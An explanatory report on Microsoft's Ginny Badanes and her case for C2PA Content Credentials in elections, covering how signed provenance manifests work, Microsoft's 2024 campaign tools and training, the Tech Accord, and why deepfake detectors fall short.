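# Ginny Badanes on content provenance and Content Credentials for elections

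## How Content Credentials work and how Microsoft came to back them, 2019 to 2023

Ginny Badanes is General Manager of Tech for Society at Microsoft, where her team works on election protection, journalism and human rights. Before joining Microsoft, she was a vice president at CMDI, a fundraising and data firm for Republican campaigns, where she advised presidential and Senate campaigns, according to her Aspen Ideas speaker biography, *Ginny Badanes*. Microsoft's policy blog lists her as head of Democracy Forward, the company's programme for protecting elections and the institutions around them, from January 2023 to July 2024, and under her present title in September 2026.

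Badanes argues that campaigns, election offices and newsrooms should attach provenance records to the media they publish, showing where each file came from, who made it and how it has changed. She recommends the open technical standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. Records that follow the standard are publicly known as Content Credentials. Her case depends on what such a record can prove, which is less than the word "credential" suggests.

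### From a prototype to a shared standard

Microsoft took up provenance as one of two responses to deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI so that someone appears to say or do something they did not. The other response was a detector, software that estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered a file. Microsoft announced one, Video Authenticator, in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election. A detector works from the finished file, with no help from whoever made it, and it makes mistakes. Provenance instead relies on an honest publisher to sign a file so that other people can check it later.

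Microsoft researchers built a first provenance prototype in 2019, according to the company's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. Their work for the news media began with Project Origin. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, the project's technical specification later went into C2PA, and the parts specific to newsrooms went to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC now keeps a list of verified news publishers.

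Other organisations were working towards the same goal. Parsons and Rosenthol (2024), presenting C2PA to the web standards body W3C, began their timeline with a meeting of 50 organisations in San Jose and a white paper written with Microsoft, the BBC, the human rights group Witness and the forensics researcher Hany Farid, among others. C2PA formed in 2021 under the Linux Foundation, with five members on its steering committee. It published version 1.0 of the specification in January 2022, after a public review. By 2023, Adobe, Leica, Nikon, Sony, Truepic and Microsoft had working code. The shared format mattered more than any one company's prototype because a voter's browser can check a photo from a Nikon camera that passed through Adobe's software only if all three support that format.

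### What is inside a Content Credential

Engineers call a single Content Credential a manifest. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), a manifest consists of a set of assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera or program produced it, when, and what edits followed. One field gives the type of source, and C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) lists the main cases: a model generated the file entirely, AI enhanced it, a device captured it, or a person edited it. The specification separates assertions that the signer makes ("created") from those that the signing software collected from elsewhere ("gathered"). Information that a person types in belongs on the gathered list. If a campaign staffer types a caption, the signature protects it against later tampering, but C2PA does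 not attribute the caption to the signer.

At least one assertion must tie the manifest to the file with a hash. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, one of the three functions C2PA allows, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string. Changing one pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. Because the manifest contains the hash and usually sits inside the file it describes, the signing software leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation.

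The claim is a list of the assertions, with a hash of each one. The signing software then applies a digital signature to the claim. Writing *H* for the hash function, the chain looks like this:

- file hash = *H*(the file's bytes, minus the manifest), stored in one of the assertions
- claim = a list containing *H*(assertion 1), *H*(assertion 2) and so on
- signature = the claim, signed with the signer's private key

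If a forger alters a signed photo, the file no longer matches the hash recorded in the assertion. The forger can update that hash, but then the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. Correcting the claim invalidates the signature, and making a new signature in the same name requires the signer's private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The forger can still remove the whole manifest or replace it with one signed under a different name.

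### Certificates and the list of trusted signers

A public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to connect it to a name. The certificate is a small file in which a certificate authority (a company or body that vouches for identities online) states who holds the key. Websites use the same kind of certificate for secure connections. To check a certificate, software traces it back to an authority it already trusts, and C2PA maintains a Trust List of such authorities for this purpose.

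C2PA established an official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025). Until recently, checking software relied on an unofficial list that the coalition kept internally. A public conformance programme now runs the official list, and any organisation that operates a certificate authority can apply if it meets the coalition's certificate policy. The IPTC has a separate list of news publishers. Paquin's *trust lists*, a note on design options, leaves the choice of list to the validator, which may be a program, a platform or a person, so two programs that work correctly can give different answers about the same signer.

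In C2PA's basic design, the signer is often the maker of the camera or editing program rather than the photographer or the campaign, so the signature is easy to misread. *Identity Assertion* (2024), an add-on specification from Creator Assertions, lets a person or organisation sign a further statement that links their identity to the file and describes their role in making it. An organisation can also hold its own signing certificate. Who signed matters a great deal for election media, because a signature showing that a recognised program exported a photo does not establish that the Rivera campaign released it.

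Certificates expire, and authorities sometimes revoke them after someone steals the keys. C2PA therefore encourages signers to get a time-stamp from an independent service, which proves that the signature existed on a given date. With a trusted time-stamp, software can still validate a photo years later if the certificate was valid on the day of signing. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires, which matters for a campaign that shuts down after election day.

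### A rally photo on its way to a voter

Suppose a campaign photographs a rally and exports the picture through a signing tool like those Microsoft later offered to campaigns. The tool writes a manifest containing the date, a thumbnail, an action labelled "created", a source type showing that the picture came from a camera, and the file hash. It then signs the claim with the campaign's certificate, adds a time-stamp and embeds the signed manifest in the JPEG.

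A newspaper's photo desk downloads the picture and opens it in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program first checks the campaign's manifest and keeps the result. The desk then crops the picture to show the candidate and part of the crowd. C2PA's *Content Credentials* requires the program to list the campaign's photo as an "ingredient" of the new one, with the relationship "parentOf", and to record that it opened the photo. The program can also record "cropped" as an action. It computes a hash of the cropped file and signs a second manifest with the newspaper's certificate. The picture file now contains both manifests, and the newspaper's is the active one because it comes last.

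A voter sees the photo on a site that supports Content Credentials. In its guidance for designers, C2PA recommends an icon on or beside the picture, which opens a summary when the voter clicks or hovers over it. Before showing the summary, the site's software does roughly the following, though not necessarily in this order:

1. It finds the active manifest and reads the claim.
2. It traces the newspaper's certificate to an authority on a trust list, and checks the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
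3. It verifies the signature on the claim.
4. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the hash in the claim.
5. It recomputes the hash of the picture itself and compares that too.

The voter then reads that the newspaper cropped and published the picture, and that the original came from the Rivera campaign on a certain date.

The voter can confirm the last step in this history directly but takes the earlier one partly on the newspaper's word. The voter's software cannot check the campaign's file hash, because that hash belongs to the uncropped photo, which the voter does not have. According to C2PA's plain-language explainer, the voter relies instead on the check that the editing program made when the news desk opened the picture. The new manifest includes the result of that check.

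The newspaper could also remove some details from the campaign's manifest, such as a volunteer's location, as long as it declares the removal in its own claim. It could not remove the file hash or the list of edits, because checking software treats either removal as a failure. The list of edits may still be incomplete, since C2PA recommends but does not require that signers state whether they have included every action.

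### Valid, broken and absent credentials

The specification grades manifests as Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A Valid one also has a signature that passes verification and was made while the certificate was in force. A Trusted one also comes from a signer whose certificate leads back to a trust list. The picture must also match its hash. In ordinary speech, and in the rest of this discussion, a "valid credential" means one that passes all of these checks.

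A voter can learn from a valid credential who vouches for the file and that nobody has altered it since that party signed it. The credential does not show whether the picture represents the rally fairly. The Rivera campaign could photograph a half-empty hall from the one angle that makes it look full, sign the result, and produce a valid credential. It could also sign a deepfake and describe it as a camera capture, and the signature would still verify. C2PA acknowledges that a provenance record can support claims about a file's origin and history but cannot by itself settle whether the picture is truthful. The credential does give the voter someone to hold responsible for a false claim. That is useful in an election, but only to the extent that the voter knows the signer and the signer has a reputation to lose.

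A broken credential means that at least one check has failed. Someone may have tampered with the picture, or cropped or re-saved it in a program that kept the old manifest without updating it. The software may also have fetched the wrong manifest from a remote address, and C2PA acknowledges that a validator cannot tell this kind of mismatch from an altered file. So a voter should no longer treat the named signer as the source of this copy, but has no proof that anyone forged it, let alone that the signer did. C2PA advises software makers not to display the contents of an invalid manifest. If they do, they must add a warning and make clear that the information does not come from the signer.

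A missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. Signing is optional, most older pictures predate the standard, and a picture can lose its manifest before it reaches the voter. The checking software can't distinguish a deepfake without a credential from a genuine snapshot without one. Asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and warns against any assumption based purely on whether a file has them. That answer is slightly awkward for a tool against deception, since a deceiver's easiest option is not to sign. The credential can help a voter confirm that a real Rivera photo came from Rivera, but it does little for a voter looking at an anonymous clip.

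### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Calling a Content Credential a "watermark" in a news report confuses two different things and misleads readers about the kind of durability to expect.

A Content Credential is normally stored as metadata, which is information kept with a file but separate from the picture or sound. Cameras have long written metadata such as the date and exposure into photos, and anyone can edit those fields without leaving a trace. The signature on a manifest reveals changes to it but doesn't keep the manifest attached to the picture, so a program that copies only the picture omits the credential.

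A watermark is a signal embedded in the picture or sound itself. Some are visible, like a logo across a photo, but the relevant ones here are slight changes to pixels or audio that people cannot perceive. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive copying that removes the metadata. It holds little information, though, usually an identifier or a pointer to a manifest stored elsewhere.

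To make a fingerprint, software computes a short code from how a picture looks or a recording sounds, without adding anything to the file. It then searches a database for a close match. A file hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it can expose tampering, but engineers design a fingerprint to stay much the same when someone shrinks or re-saves the picture. For the same reason, two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and C2PA forbids signers from using a fingerprint or a watermark in place of the file hash.

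The methods work best in combination. If the Rivera campaign's tool also watermarks the rally photo and stores a copy of the manifest online, software can find the manifest after a website has stripped it from the photo. C2PA calls this arrangement a Durable Content Credential, and a fingerprint can serve as the link instead of a watermark. Microsoft's February 2026 research found that a signed manifest linked to an imperceptible watermark could support high-confidence checks. It found that fingerprinting could not, and could be costly at large scale, though it remained useful to human investigators.

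The website that stripped the manifest has probably resized the photo too, so the file hash in the recovered manifest will not match the copy on the voter's screen. C2PA expects validation to fail in most such cases. The voter gets back a record of the original, possibly with a thumbnail, and has to compare the two pictures by eye.

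## Tools and training for campaigns and election officials, November 2023 to November 2024

A year before the 2024 US election, Microsoft promised campaigns a tool for signing their own media, called Content Credentials as a Service. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Teresa Hutson, then its corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights, described it in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023). They planned to release it in spring 2024 as a private preview, open only to users Microsoft chose, and to offer it to political campaigns first.

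Smith and Hutson started from the principle that candidates should be able to assert when content comes from their campaign and have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness. Credentials help only with the first. To give candidates recourse, Microsoft endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that would ban materially deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. The company also set up a Campaign Success Team to advise campaigns on AI and on protecting their images, and an Election Communications Hub that let election authorities reach Microsoft's security staff in the weeks before a vote.

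The announcement overstated how durable Content Credentials are. They are metadata that a website can strip out, but Smith and Hutson described them as watermarking and wrote that they would travel with a file and create "a permanent record" wherever someone published it. Smith was more careful about this three months later.

### The Tech Accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord, among them Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. New Hampshire voters had recently received robocalls that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), Smith recalled that Microsoft researchers had spent less than $20 on computing time to make convincing videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he speaks.

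The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake a candidate, an election official or another key figure in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. It leaves out research models and models meant mainly for business customers. In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the signatories made eight commitments, to run through the end of that year:

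1. develop technology to reduce the risk, such as watermarks, signed metadata or detectors
2. assess their own AI models for the risk
3. try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms
4. respond appropriately to what they find, with care for satire and political expression
5. share good practice and tools with one another
6. tell the public how they handle such content
7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics
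8. support public education

Under the accord, signatories would attach provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible", and the first commitment lists signed metadata as something their work "could include". A company could therefore keep the accord without giving any campaign the means to sign a photo. The signatories also conceded that no combination of metadata, watermarks and detectors could fully remove the risk.

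Smith made a similar concession, writing that provenance was "not sufficient by itself" because bad actors can strip the information from a file. He recommended adding an invisible watermark and exploring fingerprints as a further backup. This is roughly what C2PA calls a Durable Content Credential.

Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said the accord's language was weaker than one might have expected, according to a story carried by PBS. Orey gave the companies credit for having an interest in fair elections and said the center would watch whether they followed through. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had still not seen enough concrete action.

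### Three tools in private preview

By April 2024 US campaigns had access to the promised service, now part of a set called the Content Integrity tools. Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* (2024) opened the preview to political parties and campaigns in the EU and to news organisations around the world. Parties in the UK could apply too. The set had three parts:

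- **A web application for signing.** A campaign, newsroom or election office could add Content Credentials to media it already had. Microsoft later referred to this as Content Integrity Certify.
- **A phone app for capture.** Microsoft built it with Truepic, a company that makes software for authenticating photos. The app added credentials to a photo, video or sound recording as the phone captured it.
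- **A public website for checking.** Anyone could use Content Integrity Check to look for credentials in an image, video or audio file.

The phone app can show voters more of a photo's editing history than the web application can. With the web application, Microsoft explained, the visible history starts when the organisation adds the credential. If a campaign retouched a rally photo on Monday and signed it on Tuesday, a voter could confirm that the campaign had released it but might not learn about the retouching. The phone app's record starts when the photo is taken, but the app can't help with pictures that a campaign already has or that someone else took.

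Microsoft restricted only signing, for which political parties applied through the Campaign Success Team and newsrooms through an online form. It charged nothing through 2024. The company told readers that a valid credential would let them be certain which organisation had released a picture, but it also said that credentials alone were "not a panacea" for deepfakes and called them one critical part of a defence.

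### Training for campaigns

Microsoft also sent people to teach campaigns about deepfakes. WIRED reported in June 2024 that the company had held 90 sessions for more than 2,300 people in 20 countries. Over 40 of those sessions, with more than 600 people, took place in the United States. That averages about 15 people per session in the United States and about twice as many elsewhere.

According to WIRED, the sessions combined lessons on using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for fundraising with a short course on credentials. Microsoft's web page for campaigns, *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, also presents Content Credentials, AI workshops and Copilot together. Hutson described the sessions differently in a letter to Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had asked the accord's signatories in May 2024 what they were doing to keep it. Hutson wrote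 that the sessions covered how opponents might use deceptive AI against a campaign, what Microsoft was doing about it, and what campaigns could do for themselves, including using the Content Integrity tools, but did not mention Copilot lessons (Microsoft, 2024).

Microsoft's own totals are hard to reconcile. It reported figures in the letter and in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a page of statements from the signatories. Matt Masterson, director of information integrity on the Democracy Forward team, gave another set in a January 2025 email. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, published the email.

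| Date | Where the figure appeared | Sessions | Participants | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft, forecast up to the US election | hundreds | nearly 1,000 | four continents |
| June 2024 | WIRED | 90 | more than 2,300 | 20 countries |
| September 2024 | AI Elections Accord | more than 150 | more than 4,700 | 23 countries |
| January 2025 | Brennan Center, from Masterson's email | hundreds | over 3,000 | more than 20 countries |

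The audience had passed the May forecast by June, but the final total is lower than September's. The company may have counted different groups, since the September figure refers to "political stakeholders" and Masterson's to parties and campaigns, but it did not explain the difference. It seems safe to say that several thousand people attended. None of these figures measures how many of them went on to sign anything.

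### The session at the Republican convention

In July 2024 Badanes and a Microsoft colleague, Ashley O'Rourke, gave one of these sessions at the Republican National Convention. The group All in Together hosted the session, which Shelton (2024) covered for CNN in *As the RNC ends, swing states' efforts to fight misinformation ramp up*.

The presenters first showed the audience three images: a soldier in a war zone, a band playing in the street and a smiling selfie. They asked people to raise a hand if they thought AI had made the pictures. Several correctly guessed which were real, and others could not tell. Badanes and O'Rourke then covered common signs of a deepfake, ways to label content, and how to plan a response and report a fake.

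Badanes said the purpose was to prepare people in politics, who she wanted to keep track of deepfakes and think through what they would do if one involved their own candidate or organisation. In Shelton's account, O'Rourke came closest to the argument for provenance, saying that campaigns need voters to trust the photos, statements and videos they release and that deepfakes were undermining that trust. O'Rourke also thought that some of the most believable fakes showed local officials and candidates, not federal ones.

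About ten days earlier, on 5 July, Badanes had set out the plan for both parties' conventions in Microsoft's *Combatting AI deepfakes* (2024). Microsoft would train people from both parties without endorsing either. It would also run a public campaign, "Check. Recheck. Vote", to urge Americans to verify sources and direct them to official election information. She called voters' ability to recognise warning signs and judge content critically "the first line of defense against deepfakes". Hutson had used nearly the same words to Warner in May, so the phrase was as much the company's as her own. Badanes mentioned tools to authenticate content later in the post, in a list of other steps.

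If politically engaged adults in the training session's hand-raising exercise couldn't agree on which of three pictures was real, a voter scrolling on a phone will probably do no better. Hutson told Warner that Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz was meant partly to show people how hard it is to identify an AI image by eye. Badanes later concluded that visual signs no longer help. The parts of the session that didn't depend on spotting fakes have held up better, since a campaign can still decide in advance who will answer a fake and where to report it.

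### Election officials

Microsoft had fewer results to report from its work with election officials, and it did not run the best-known exercises for them. Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, ran a two-day exercise in Mesa in December 2023 for representatives of all 15 counties. Election administrators faced simulated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and natural disasters, and the disruptions included deepfakes. According to CyberScoop's *Training days*, the exercise opened with brief remarks from Fontes that turned out to be AI-generated.

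The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop Exercises* lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the technology organisations that attended to share their knowledge. The Brennan Center and The Election Group helped write parts of the exercise. Shelton reported that by July 2024 Fontes had held six exercises involving AI and deepfakes and had extended them to law enforcement and the national media.

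In the letter to Warner, Microsoft said it had taken part in an Arizona exercise and spoken to members of the National Association of Secretaries of State about the risks of AI. Hutson did not say who represented the company at either event, so neither can be attributed to Badanes. Election authorities had the same access to the Content Integrity tools as parties and candidates.

Microsoft reached more officials through grants. With OpenAI, it funded International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, to write an AI curriculum for election authorities. According to the email that the Brennan Center published, training based on it had reached the national election bodies of 26 countries in the Asia-Pacific region and the Balkans by January 2025.

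### Harm and remedy from the same companies

WIRED's June article also accused technology companies of supplying both the harm and the remedy. A firm that sells image generators and AI assistants was teaching campaigns to use them, and then offering protection against similar tools.

In explaining the accord, Smith acknowledged that Microsoft both makes tools that can produce deepfakes and runs services where they spread. Signing a campaign's photographs doesn't prevent chatbots from giving wrong answers. Reporting on the wider release of the Content Integrity tools, The Decoder pointed out that Microsoft's own chatbot had spread false information about election results.

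Microsoft's letter to Warner came before WIRED's article, but it is the company's fullest account of its side. Hutson wrote that Microsoft attached Content Credentials to every image from its most popular consumer generators, including Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot, and to images from its business tools on Azure OpenAI. Company policy banned deceptive AI election content, and Microsoft had added guardrails to limit its creation. Candidates could report deepfakes of themselves through a portal. Microsoft also gave access to its classifiers, staff and data to TrueMedia, a non-profit that offered journalists and governments free detection tools.

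These measures partly address the criticism. An attentive viewer can learn from the credential on a Copilot image that AI made the image, but only if nobody has removed the credential, and Smith had already conceded that bad actors would. The portal covered only content on Microsoft's services, such as LinkedIn and Xbox, so candidates had to report fakes of themselves on other platforms to the companies that ran them.

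Microsoft's commercial interest does not affect whether a signature verifies. The standard is open, and campaigns could get help elsewhere. Adobe told the AI Elections Accord that it had worked with the party conventions to put verifiable attribution on official materials. WIRED's point is a stronger objection to the training. A campaign worker who hears about fundraising with Copilot and protection from deepfakes in the same hour cannot easily separate the safety advice from the sales pitch. Microsoft's commercial interest is also a good reason for someone else to check how well the programme worked.

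### How the signatories kept the accord

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) came closest to such a check. It reviewed three sets of statements from the accord's signatories, which by then numbered 27: their replies to Warner, the progress reports on the accord's website, and their answers to the center's own request in December 2024. About 85 per cent of the companies had replied to Warner, but fewer than half had done either of the other two. Microsoft was one of six that did all three.

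The Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment and kept the best rating from the three sets. Its scoring table shows that Microsoft met six of the eight commitments and OpenAI met all eight. The content tools counted towards developing technology, and the training sessions towards public awareness. Microsoft got "partially met" for transparency because it had published no reports on how much deceptive election content it had removed. When the accord was signed, Smith had promised an annual transparency report with data. Microsoft got "not met" for assessing its own models for election risks because none of its three statements mentioned such an assessment. The company may have done no assessment, or it may have done one and not reported it.

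Microsoft's six "Met" ratings out of eight mean only that it described relevant work in enough detail. The center explained in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that its reviewers assumed good faith, accepted what companies wrote as true, and used no outside information to verify it. A campaign tool with ten users could earn the same rating as one with ten thousand.

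The center blamed the accord for much of this. The signatories had not agreed on common measures of progress or given outside groups a way to audit them. The center recommended that any future agreement include detailed reporting rules and independent audits, paid for from a common pool. It also argued that voluntary promises could not replace enforceable regulation.

### How many campaigns used the tools

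Microsoft does not appear to have published a figure for how many campaigns used the Content Integrity tools. Hutson gave Warner no figure, though the senator had asked specifically about candidates' and officials' use of credentials. The September progress update mentions a pilot for campaigns and news organisations but does not give the number of participants. A month before the election, Ho wrote in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a feature for Microsoft, that "several" political, elections and media organisations were using the tools. The signing application was still in private preview.

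Microsoft shared figures much more freely for its public advertising. By September, its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and drawn almost three million engagements, less than one per cent of the number reached. The American campaign produced more than 30 million impressions and over 20,000 visits to official election websites. Because Microsoft shared these figures so readily, the lack of one for signed content suggests that few political campaigns signed much, though it doesn't prove it.

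Masterson told the Brennan Center by email that Arizona's Secretary of State, Fontes, had just become the first chief election official to use Content Credentials to give voters a signal of trust. Fontes announced that pilot on 13 January 2025. So by Microsoft's account, no chief election official had used credentials this way during the 2024 election, although the company had been offering the tools to election authorities since at least May 2024.

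The pilot began with photos of the opening day of Arizona's legislature. In the press release, which Truepic reposted as *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), Fontes compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos" and said he would encourage other leaders to adopt them. His office added that it would not always be able to put credentials on official media, and that voters would not always be able to see them. It told voters to stay alert to manipulated content.

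## Her case for provenance after the 2024 elections

Less than three months after Arizona's pilot began, Badanes made her case for provenance at length in *Episode 301 Deep Dive* (2025) of the cybersecurity podcast KBKast, which aired on 2 April. She was visiting Sydney, where Microsoft was preparing for Australia's coming election, and the interviewer asked what Australians could learn from the American election.

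### How much AI mattered in 2024

Badanes recalled that many people had begun 2024 fearing an AI catastrophe in the elections, which did not happen. As far as Microsoft could tell, she said, AI had not changed the outcome of any election. Russia, Iran and China had all been active around the US election, but she could not say whether they had influenced anyone. She said most of the Russian videos contained no AI because older methods still worked.

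Where people did use AI to deceive, she thought audio had been more effective than video. Recordings of public figures are plentiful, a voice is easier to copy, and audio fakes are especially hard to detect. One of her examples was the New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden. She believed the man behind it had gone to jail. Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the consultant who commissioned the call was facing a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges in December 2024. The magician he hired to make the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

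Tuquero's review supports most of what Badanes said about 2024. The expected flood of AI misinformation never came, and the viral falsehoods relied mainly on text posts, pictures taken out of context and "cheap fakes", which are real footage deceptively edited without AI. Foreign operations more often used actors, as in a Russian-linked video of a woman who falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* also cites a low worldwide count of 215 deceptive election deepfakes across all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, though this covers only the fakes that somebody found.

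Her claim about audio is less well supported. The AI material that Tuquero highlighted for its wide reach included images and memes about the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio, and researchers at Purdue University found that most of the political deepfakes in their database were satire. Badanes may still be right about fakes intended to deceive, which her team followed closely, but she gave examples rather than a count.

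Researchers disagree about why the 2024 elections were so calm. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Microsoft researcher Madeleine Daepp credited prevention. On a Microsoft Research podcast that Badanes hosted after the US vote (Badanes, Daepp and Ness, *Ideas*), Daepp said that early prosecutions, training for candidates and public reporting on foreign operations had limited the fakes. Her colleague Robert Osazuwa Ness was more reluctant to say the danger had passed, because fakes about local candidates may never reach the national press.

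If Simon and Altay are right, better fakes will still change few votes, but on Daepp's view the calm will last only as long as the effort does. Badanes leaned towards Daepp's view and warned that 2024 might not be typical. Fakes have multiplied since then. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) found AI-made attack ads "everywhere" by June 2026, though this doesn't show whether they change votes.

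### Why detectors are not enough

Microsoft's first response to deepfakes had included a detector, so Badanes was partly describing the limits of her own company's work. She told KBKast that detectors usually give a strong indication when AI has generated a whole image, and she called them an important part of a broader strategy. She had been harsher in an earlier interview, Ipsos' *What it will take to help people trust AI for democracy*, where she said detection could never become reliable because the technology for making fakes was improving too fast.

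Her first objection was uncertainty. She pointed out that a detector that is 85 per cent accurate is still not 100 per cent accurate. The problem is worse than that figure suggests when fakes are rare, though she did not make this point. As an invented example, suppose that an election office runs 2,000 clips through a detector, that 20 of them are fakes, and that the detector is right 85 per cent of the time on fakes and genuine clips alike.

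| | Fakes | Genuine clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 17 | 297 | 314 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 1,683 | 1,686 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The detector catches 17 of the 20 fakes, but only about one in 18 of the clips it flags is fake. Even a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag about as many genuine clips as fakes. Flags are much more reliable when a journalist submits only suspicious clips. If half of those are fake, 85 per cent of the flagged clips will be fake. This favours the way Microsoft was using detectors through TrueMedia, which gave journalists and governments a scorecard on files they were already worried about. Badanes said that people had to understand how to read those scorecards, in Center for Democracy & Technology's *Future of Speech Online* (2024).

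She also expected deceivers to adapt. Once a detector is available, engineers can work out what it looks for and change their fakes to get past it. The developers then improve the detector, and the cycle starts again. She said it was hard to know at any moment which side was ahead. On the *Ideas* podcast, Daepp described a simple version of the attack, in which someone runs the fake through the detector and adds a little random noise to the file.

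Badanes's last objection concerned real files with small AI edits. A photograph taken after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, in July 2024, showed him with his fist raised and blood on his face, surrounded by Secret Service agents. Someone circulated a version in which the agents were smiling, to support a story that the government had tried to kill him. Detectors gave mixed results, she said, because most of the picture was real. People could debunk it by eye, but only because they already knew the original.

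Ness described the reverse problem, in which some tools take a script, search a library of real footage and assemble a short video to match. AI has produced the video, but none of the footage is synthetic, so a detector has nothing to find.

More recent tests do not suggest that ordinary voters have easy access to a good detector. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes Brennan Center tests in which most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the files themselves. The best purpose-built detectors may do much better, but a voter with a suspicious clip is more likely to have a chatbot than one of those.

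### Context instead of a verdict

On KBKast, Badanes called provenance "really promising" and said the industry was moving away from "is it AI or not" towards more context about where a file came from and who stands behind it. In one of her examples, a camera that supports C2PA can sign a photo as it takes it, and LinkedIn can show the record when someone uploads the photo there. In the other, a picture from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator gets a credential, so a LinkedIn user who hovers over it sees that AI generated it.

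Badanes had put the idea more sharply on the *Ideas* podcast, after Daepp described Project Providence, a Microsoft and Truepic app that people were using in Ukraine to document war crimes. The app records the time and location of each photo and lets a journalist confirm later that the pixels are unchanged. Badanes replied that the use of AI should be one fact among others in a picture's history. Using AI "doesn't make it true or false", she said, and viewers could draw their own conclusions. She had also told Ipsos she hoped that more information about news publishers would let readers develop trust on their own terms.

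The evidence from 2024 supports this approach more than it supports AI detectors. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* describes a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi in which he appeared to predict that Narendra Modi would win. Gandhi had said that Modi would not win, and someone had cut out the word "not". A perfect AI detector would find no AI in the clip, but anyone who compared it with a signed copy of the full speech would see the cut.

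Badanes said provenance would let campaigns vouch for their own material. If a candidate's team signs what it releases, people can know that a file "authentically" came from that candidate. She also mentioned a commercial use, because the same record makes it harder for people to pass off someone else's content as their own. Campaigns have received similar advice from outside Microsoft. In The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged them to invest heavily in provenance for their authentic releases.

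Badanes hoped that the public would come to look for a seal on media as they look for the lock icon beside a web address. The comparison fits in that both depend on certificates most users never examine, but it also shows how a seal could be misread. The lock shows that the connection to a site is secure, but a scammer's site can have one too. People who took the lock to mean that a site is honest were mistaken, and they could easily make the same mistake by taking a Content Credential to mean that a picture is true.

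There is also a more practical difference. Browsers can warn users about any site without a secure connection because nearly every legitimate site now has one, but most genuine photos are unsigned, so it would not make sense to warn voters about every unsigned photo. Suppose that, in the invented example above, publishers had signed 100 of the 1,980 genuine clips and no forger had signed anything. The credentials would identify the source of those 100 clips with no false alarms, but the office would still have 1,900 unsigned clips, including all 20 fakes.

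### The Harris rally video

Badanes's best example of a sophisticated fake shows the uses and limits of signing. Russian operatives took a real video of Harris speaking at a rally and inserted one line of AI-generated audio, a derogatory remark about Trump and the attempt on his life. Badanes said the edit was so subtle that nobody could tell without analysis that Harris had not said it. The video did not spread far, and people debunked it fairly quickly.

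If the Harris campaign had signed the original, the new audio would have invalidated the credential, so the forgers would have removed it before the altered copy reached voters. Almost no political videos online have a credential, so its absence would not have marked the copy as a fake.

The signed original would still have been useful to anyone who looked for it. A reporter could have confirmed that it came from the campaign, compared the two versions and found the extra line. That might have saved hours, which matter in the last days of a campaign. But a determined sceptic could answer that the campaign had cut an embarrassing remark from its own copy before signing it. An independent broadcaster's signed recording would be harder to dismiss.

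The picture of the smiling agents presents the same difficulty. Badanes used it to show where detectors struggle, but provenance would not have flagged it either. Provenance would have helped people find and trust the genuine photograph, which was already famous. It would be more valuable for a less famous picture, provided that someone had signed the original and viewers knew where to look.

Provenance is even weaker against robocalls. C2PA covers audio files, but someone who answers the phone hears a voice and has no file to check. If Badanes was right that audio deepfakes were the most effective kind in 2024, the remedy she favoured did least against them.

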